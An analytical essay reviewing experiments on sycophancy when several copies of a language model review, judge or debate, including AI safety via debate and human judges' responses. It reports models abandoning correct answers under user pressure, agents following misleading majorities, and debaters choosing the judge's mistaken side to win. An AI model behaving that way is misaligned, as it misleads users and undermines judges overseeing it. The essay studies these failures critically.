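In a pilot with 100 problems, Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found that a second copy of a model rejected more of the first copy's solutions than a reviewer from another model family did, though copies might be expected to find the same mistakes plausible. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote one solution to each problem, and different reviewers judged the same solutions. A second copy of Flash-Lite rejected 85% of the wrong solutions and 35% of the right ones, while gpt-oss-20b, the reviewer from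 another family, rejected 56% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Some of the difference is an artefact, because 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals.

Accuracy rose from 52% to 64% when gpt-oss-20b reviewed the solver's answers. It rose to 58% when a copy of the solver reviewed them, a gain that could be due to chance. The copy mistakenly rejected 18 correct answers, and it did little damage only because the solver ignored 15 of those rejections. In the other three cases, the solver replaced its correct answer with a wrong one.

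### A judge with a critic, and a judge over other judges

Developers also use language models to grade answers. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a judge to score two answers to the same prompt. A critic, whose prompt encouraged it to disagree, then read the verdict and gave its own, and the judge could revise. This went on for three rounds.

To measure bias, the researchers repeated the procedure after changing something that should not affect which answer is better. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, asked for step-by-step reasoning first, or added a statement that most people preferred one answer. That last change is the nearest to a user's stated view, and both judge and critic read it. The *consistency rate* over $N$ pairs of answers is the share of verdicts that stay the same:

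$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i = y_i^{\text{changed}}\big]$$

The table shows this rate, in percent, for the statement about most people's preference. In every row, the judge and the critic were copies of the same model, and each figure is an average over two sets of questions.

| Model | Judge alone | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B | 71 | 67 | 66 |
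| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 67 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 75 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 68 | 68 |

When Ma and colleagues combined the four kinds of change, consistency across all pairings, including mixed ones, fell by 7 to 10 points in the first round. For the majority's preference alone, it fell by 3 to 6 points. Consistency did not recover in later rounds, except by about half a point in the third round for the majority's preference.

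Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Their experiment establishes that a critic made the verdicts less stable, but only suggests that it made them more biased, because verdicts can also change by chance. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 90% of the time, whatever most people are said to prefer. Two separate runs then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If an argumentative critic lowers the judge's rate to 80%, two runs agree only 68% of the time, a drop of 14 points with no bias toward the majority. The measure also counts a verdict that moves away from the majority's preference the same as one that moves toward it. Running each unchanged debate twice would have shown how much of the drop in consistency was noise.

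In a second design, several judges worked independently and a *meta-judge* read all their verdicts. It either selected one, as in best-of-N selection, or wrote its own, and the two methods gave about the same results. Consistency was on average only 1.4 points lower than for a single judge, and 2 to 3 points lower for the majority's preference. This design looks much safer than the debate, but its judges were different models and no prompt encouraged them to disagree. Either difference might explain the better result, and no panel made up only of copies was tested.

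### Senior agents and the majority below them

Many systems now split a long task among several agents, which report to a senior agent that writes the final answer. If the user's opinion has biased all the reports, they will look like a consensus to the senior agent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested how eight recent models handle a misleading majority, although they wrote the reports in advance and included no user.

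In one task, agents decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. They could read the paper, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it. The agents sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, and the rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

Some of those agents may have judged the paper differently from the conference. To check, Xie and colleagues had the models decide from the paper alone, and the models went against the conference's decision 31% of the time. The reviews therefore raised that rate by about 17 percentage points on average, but by none for Claude Opus 5 and by 47 for GLM-5.3. In a smaller test with four models, the agents followed the vague reviews 28% of the time when these outnumbered the detailed one two to one, 53% at three to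 one and 62% at four to one. Removing all the numerical scores hardly changed the results, so the agents were responding to the reviews' arguments.

A prompt that listed the senior agent's duties, including deciding independently, reduced how often it followed the majority from 48% to 28%. The prompt also reduced agreement with a majority whose reviews were detailed and matched the conference's decision, from 99% to 91%. It therefore worked partly by making the agents more likely to disagree in general, which would make their decisions worse when the majority, or the user it agrees with, is right.

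Under the ordinary prompt, the second senior agent rarely changed the outcome. It made the final decision and had the same paper and reviews as the first senior agent, yet it followed that agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases.

The agents did far better when they could look up the facts. In simulated court rulings, they repeated a false procedural fact from one lawyer's argument only 2.9% of the time, though some may have remembered the real case. Likewise, a user's false claim may do less harm when the senior agent has a file that contradicts it than when the agent must use judgement to reject it.

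In a task based on parliamentary inquiries, 47% of the agents' citations repeated a witness's finding without either of the limitations the witness had attached. The rate was 33% with the list of duties. These figures are rough because human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as dropping a limitation. Still, if a subordinate copy warned that a conclusion rested only on the user's word, the final report could omit that warning.

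According to Xie and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that groups of agents could not reliably combine decisive evidence held by different members. In separate experiments on building games, a prompt that set up a chief executive made little difference. These results concern how well groups share information and organise work, and do not measure agreement with a user.

### One model that reconsiders

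In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham studied a simpler arrangement, in which a single model revises its own answer. Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show whether scaffolding amplifies sycophancy.

Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive. In one condition, the user then told the model it was wrong and gave the opposite verdict. In another, the model listed three reasons for each verdict and decided again, with no opinion from the user. Jittham reports that the user's contradiction raised sycophancy by 12.8 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 6.3.

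The first figure measures the change in the share of hotel reviews the models called truthful, not how often they agreed with the user. The user always contradicted the model, so a model that had said "truthful" gave in by saying "deceptive". GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of the reviews truthful. If it had given in every time, that share would have dropped to 7.5%, and by this measure its sycophancy would have fallen by 85 points. Truthful verdicts also rose by about 6 points when the models reflected with no claim from the user, so much of the rise may be unrelated to deference.

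The reported numbers also conflict. The shifts listed for the six models average 11.2 points, not 12.8. Contradiction turned 19.4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy by about 13 points, twice the reported loss. GPT-4.1's figures are impossible. It reportedly changed 31 verdicts, but only 15 of its first verdicts were "deceptive", so at least 16 changes must have been from "truthful" to "deceptive". Truthful verdicts should therefore have become less common, but they reportedly rose by 4 points.

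The share of changed verdicts is a more sensible measure. Models changed 15 to 34% of their verdicts when the user contradicted them, far more than when the user only asked whether they were sure. Even if those figures are accurate, they only measure how a user affects a single model. To show that extra rounds of revision amplify the effect, an experiment would have to keep the user's claim the same and vary the number of rounds.

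### Whether the reviewer has heard the user

A reviewer needs to see the draft but not necessarily the user's opinions, and some research systems already limit what the reviewer sees. In *CoWriter* (2026), a writing assistant, the reviewer reads the document and the writing goal but not the conversation with the user. In *AutoResearch* (2026), a system for running scientific studies, the critic starts without the reasoning of the agent whose work it evaluates. Both are sensible precautions, but the designs alone are not evidence that a reviewer becomes less deferential.

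*Challenging the Evaluator* comes closer to testing this question. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and were then shown another model's full argument for a different answer. They chose that answer 56% of the time when the argument was presented as the user's reply, and 44% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side as a judge. They gave up right answers in 45% of cases when replying to the user and 31% when judging. GPT-4o mini was an exception and changed its answer more often as a judge. The judging prompt changed the layout as well as the apparent speaker, so the user's involvement may explain only part of the gap.

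Wording made a bigger difference. A bare assertion in a user's voice, such as "The answer should be C", won 84.5% of the time, but the same answer won only 24% of the time when a more formal prompt asked the model to assess it. These are older models, but the gap is large enough that developers who must pass a user's opinion to a reviewer should try presenting it as a claim to check. The opinion may also be about the work itself. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a prompt suggesting that code is already clean, which may lead the model to overlook its faults.

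Hiding the conversation from a reviewer may not help much when it contains no opinion. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviewers that saw only the draft scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for those that saw the full conversation, a gap that could easily be chance. The draft-only reviewers did reliably beat a second review within the same conversation, which scored 21.7%. Song did not measure sycophancy.

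A critic that is unaffected by a misleading cue can make a judge less susceptible to it. Ma and colleagues modified an older Qwen model so that the order of two answers could not affect it, then used it as the critic. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini alone gave the same verdict 79% of the time when the answers were swapped. This fell to 65% after three rounds with a copy of itself as critic, but rose to 83% with the modified critic. A copy that hasn't read the user's opinion might help in the same way, although the critic in this experiment was also a different model from the judge. The modified model made little difference as one of several judges reporting to a meta-judge, partly because the meta-judge seldom chose its verdicts.

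The evidence for telling a critic to look for sycophancy is weaker. In *The Silicon Mirror*, Shah (2026) built a system that estimates how hard a user is pushing, adjusts the model's instructions and has a critic send back drafts that accept a false premise. The system reduced sycophantic answers from Claude Sonnet 4 from 9.6% to 1.4%, but simply telling the model to be truthful reduced them to 2.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system reduced them from 46% to 14%, while the simple instruction reduced them to 8.5%. The system never rated the pressure on Gemini high enough for the critic to intervene, so the critic did not contribute to the drop to 14%.

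How much a developer gains by hiding the user's opinion from the reviewer should depend on whether the writer revises its drafts when the reviewer objects. Suppose 10 in 100 drafts make certain false claims when the user hasn't stated them, and 40 in 100 do when the user has, a user effect of 30 points. A reviewer that hasn't read the user's claims objects to 80% of the false drafts, whether or not the user made any claims. A reviewer that has read them objects to only 40% because it defers more to the user. Every draft that the writer changes becomes correct. The table gives the user effect after review.

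| | Writer acts on a third of objections | Writer acts on nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has not read the claim | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Reviewer has read the claim | 27.3 | 22.8 |

Hiding the claim reduces the user effect by about 5 points when the writer mostly ignores criticism and by about 14 points when the writer usually complies. Even with the deferential reviewer, the effect stays below the original 30 points. To amplify the effect, that reviewer would also have to object to correct drafts because they contradict the user. If the compliant writer switched to the user's answer after 30% of such objections, the reviewer would have to object to more than 40% of the correct drafts before the review amplified the effect.

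## Experiments with people as judges of, or participants in, the discussion

A user and a group of copies can also agree more because the user changes, by adopting the group's view or becoming more confident in their own. Copies that know who will judge them may choose arguments to suit that person.

### Two copies before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest between two copies of a model as a way to help people train models that know more than their trainers. The copies see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information, so one copy can win only if the other loses. In the common debate protocol of Du and colleagues, by contrast, the copies have no side to defend.

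Suppose two copies debate where the judge should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, rather than compare every fact about the two places. The proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a copy that repeats the judge's mistake should lose to a copy that exposes it.

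Many later experiments assign the copies opposite sides. One copy then has to argue for the judge's opinion and the other against it, whether or not the judge has stated that opinion. This prevents the simplest kind of sycophancy and makes the user effect on the copies' positions zero. The judge's opinion can still influence how well each copy argues and how the judge decides.

In the original proposal, however, Irving and colleagues wanted the copies to be free to choose their answers, even the same one, so that neither would have to defend something false. They assigned sides only for experiments. They also worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Their suggested remedies included taking a majority vote of several judges and giving more weight to people who judge well.

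Early tests of whether such debates help judges had mixed results. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debates of one or two rounds about a short story did not make judges more accurate in a 2022 experiment. Judges did become more accurate in a 2023 experiment, in which the debates were longer and judges could ask questions but not read the story. Neither result shows what happens when the judge starts with an opinion.

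### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges decided whether factual claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They answered before and after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o. In some sessions, two copies argued opposite sides, while in others a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for a side chosen at random.

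Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. Over 448 sessions with a single adviser, it went from 61% to 60%. Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 percentage points. The single adviser lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by 7 points and raised that of sceptical judges by 5, but the study was too small to establish that the two groups respond differently.

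The results are more informative when split by whether the adviser took the judge's side. The next table gives the percentage of judges who changed their answer. The debate figures are calculated from the totals Rahman and colleagues report.

| | Judge was right at first, wrong afterwards | Judge was wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the judge's answer | 10 | 19 |
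| One adviser, arguing against it | 51 | 75 |
| Debate between two copies | 15 | 45 |

The condition in the first row most resembles a sycophantic assistant. Judges who were wrong and heard their own answer defended stayed wrong 81% of the time, compared with 55% after a debate. An adviser who argued against the judge corrected more mistakes than debate did, but also talked half of the correct judges out of the right answer. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges gave up their first answer in 60% of sessions where the adviser opposed it.

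Debate moved people toward the truth on average, but they still kept their first answer in 74% of debates, compared with 86% of sessions with an agreeing adviser. The study had no condition in which judges reconsidered their answers without help, so some of the corrections may have nothing to do with the arguments.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing one adviser and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying "50% sure" every time.

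The comparison is a little unfair to single models. An adviser assigned a random side argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant can choose the answer it thinks is right. The experiment shows that two opposed copies are better than one persuasive copy arguing a random side, but not that they are better than one copy trying to be accurate.

### Debaters who pick the judge's side

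Copies that can choose which side to defend may choose the one the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with four models: o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first asked the models for their own views on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers. Then they told each model that it had to convince a judge, described the judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. The description always suggested that the judge would disagree with the model. For instance, a model that had put duty above revenge might be given a judge who approved of vigilante justice.

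All four models abandoned their own view much more often when the prompt described such a judge than when it described none. Claude and Gemini did so more often when they would be the judge's only adviser, and the two OpenAI models did so more often when they would face an opponent.

This is sycophancy of a sort, but the researchers had told the models to win by convincing the judge, and taking the judge's side is an obvious way to do that. A model asked only for the right answer might behave differently. The judge still heard both sides, because the researchers assigned the opposite side to the other model.

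Carro and colleagues also found that models won more often when they defended their own views, and they take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the actual judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, so that they won more often when defending those opinions, however well they argued. This judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and did not play the character in the description. It picked the same side of a question in 78 to 86% of repeated judgements, whoever was arguing.

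A small calculation shows when agreeing with the judge helps a debater win. Suppose the judge wrongly believes a claim, and two equally skilled copies can each choose a side. If both choose the same side, each wins half the time. If they choose different sides, the copy defending the truth wins with probability $r$. To maximize its chance of winning, a copy should therefore defend the truth if $r$ is above one half and the judge's mistake if $r$ is below one half, whatever the other copy does. So if $r$ is below one half, both copies will defend the mistake and neither will correct it.

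In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began with the wrong answer changed to the right one 45% of the time. That estimate of $r$ for those judges and debaters comes from about 165 debates, so the true value could easily be one half or slightly more, but even that would be a narrow margin. A copy that knew only the judge's first answer would have had a clearer incentive to defend it, since doing so would have won 74% of the debates. Better debaters might raise $r$, as Irving and colleagues hoped training would do. Until someone demonstrates that, assigning the sides seems safer than letting the copies choose.

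When the sides are fixed, letting debaters know the judge's beliefs seems to do little harm. Rahman and colleagues repeated their debates with model judges that played people with the same backgrounds and beliefs as the human judges. The model judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing, and 77.3% when they didn't.

### Several agents with one opinion

For a person who takes part, the discussion is more like talking with a group of friends or opponents. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the person's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The scripted arguments were the same in every condition, whether one agent gave them all or several took turns. GPT-4 added only short replies to what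 the person wrote. Any difference between the conditions should come from the number of apparent speakers, not from new arguments.

When the agents disagreed with the person, three agents were more persuasive than one. On a six-point scale, people moved 0.51 points toward the three agents and 0.16 points away from the single agent. The difference of 0.67 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large, although the groups had only about 30 people each. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents felt coercive and that people resisted, but they didn't measure this.

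The results are less clear when the agents agreed with the person, the condition that resembles a user whose own opinion comes back from several copies. People's ratings moved 0.25 points further from the middle of the scale with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. The difference between three agents and five was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not.

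A second measure casts doubt on even that result. The number of agreeing agents made no detectable difference to how far people moved toward the agents' position (p = 0.54). The two measures differ only for people who cross the middle of the scale to the side the agents opposed. The researchers used different statistical tests for the two measures, which may explain part of the discrepancy. If they don't explain all of it, some of the apparent strengthening came from people who abandoned a view that every agent had just supported.

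The effect on felt pressure was clearer. On a seven-point scale of how much people felt they had to agree, the average rating was 2.9 with one agreeing agent and 3.8 with five. The increase was similar with disagreeing agents. In written comments, one person reported pressure with a single agent, four with three agents and six with five. One participant compared the group of five to a high school clique.

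The agents in this experiment praised each other's points, and a host sometimes announced that they all agreed. Software that lists three separate answers might put much less pressure on a reader. The participants who met five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people tended to be more easily influenced in some conditions.

### A chatbot that agrees, and personas that don't

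*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that people defend a view more stubbornly after a chatbot has reinforced it. In the experiment, 83 people each discussed whether economic growth helps the environment with a single GPT-3.5 chatbot that always agreed with them, always disagreed or gave both sides. Each person then discussed the same question with a researcher, who argued against them from a script.

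After talking to the chatbot, 59% of the people it had opposed changed their stated position, compared with 31% of those who heard both sides and 33% of those it had agreed with. People were therefore about as likely to change position after constant agreement as after a balanced discussion. However, the measure recorded only whether a person supported the statement, opposed it or had no clear stance, so it would not show a shift from mild to strong support.

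People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot also expressed agreement more often with the human who contradicted them, in 49% of their replies, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. They may simply have picked up the chatbot's conversational style. They also trusted the agreeing chatbot more than people trusted the opposing one. Each conversation included only one chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a second or third agreeing chatbot would have any further effect.

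Models can also supply the disagreement that a group lacks. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that listens to a discussion, invents three people whom the decision would affect but who aren't in the room, and writes objections each might raise. Fulay and Roy tried it with 19 students at a three-day assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and mostly cared about the subject already, so they were the kind of like-minded group that tends to polarize.

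One invented character owned a small business and complained that the students had ignored costs. Some groups then added questions about small businesses to their list for a panel of experts. The students strongly agreed that the tool had started discussion of missing perspectives. Their ratings of their own empathy for people who disagreed with them rose from 4.8 in a survey before the assembly to 5.5 in one after the activity. But they had spent much of the day in other discussions, and there was no comparison group, so Fulay and Roy don't credit the tool with the change.

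One student worried that invented people might become an easy substitute for inviting real ones. That is a fair objection for an assembly, but it matters less for a user who is alone with several copies, since no other people would have taken part anyway. The design suggests that it would be useful to tell the copies to work out who would object to the user's view and explain why. The trial did not test whether such an instruction changes what people conclude.

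### Whether people count copies as one source

Three copies of one model that give the same answer deserve less trust than three independent experts who do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent *correlation neglect*. In the paper's model, a person consults an AI system whose evidence overlaps with their own and counts the overlap twice.

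Stated opinions can produce the same error in an extreme form. Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim, and three copies endorse it only because the user said so. The copies have added no information, so the user should remain 60% sure. If the user instead takes them for three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, the odds become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 19$$

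which is 95%. A more careful user, who realises that the copies are one model and counts them once, gets odds of 3.5, or 78%. That is still too high. Counting the copies as a single source isn't enough if the user doesn't notice that the source is the user.

Song and colleagues think people do at least make the first correction. In their experiment, more agents increased the pressure people felt, but did not significantly increase how much they said the agents' opinions had informed their own. The researchers suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself, but they did not ask participants whether they thought this. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

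The best behavioural evidence suggests the opposite. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. In separate runs, GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its written specifications and from both. Half of the participants saw only the verdict based on both, and half saw all three verdicts. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict based on both was right 75% of the time, both when the other two agreed and when they disagreed.

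Seeing all three verdicts made people more likely to follow the combined one. When it was right, they followed it 75% of the time instead of 70%, and when it was wrong, 64% instead of 58%. The increase came from cars on which the separate verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing this made no difference to people's decisions. Agreement among runs of one model therefore persuaded people even though, for these cars, it did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

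The participants had some reason to do this, since the runs had looked at different evidence, and agreement between a photograph and a specification sheet is usually informative. Mishra and colleagues had deliberately chosen cars for which it was not. Agreement among copies that have all read the same prompt is much less informative, but it looks the same to a reader.

Other findings suggest that people won't reliably discount copies. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds and gradually settled on shared descriptions. People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance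 weakened when the group contained many agents. Choosing a description is very different from judging a disputed claim, so this is only weak evidence that a larger number of agents can make people less cautious.

A simple experiment could test directly whether people discount agreement among copies. Participants would see three matching answers that support their stated opinion, and only the explanation of where the answers came from would vary. One group would read that three different systems had answered, a second that one model had answered three times, and a third that one model had answered three times after reading their opinion. If people discount copies properly, their confidence should rise less in the second group than in the first, and hardly at all in the third.
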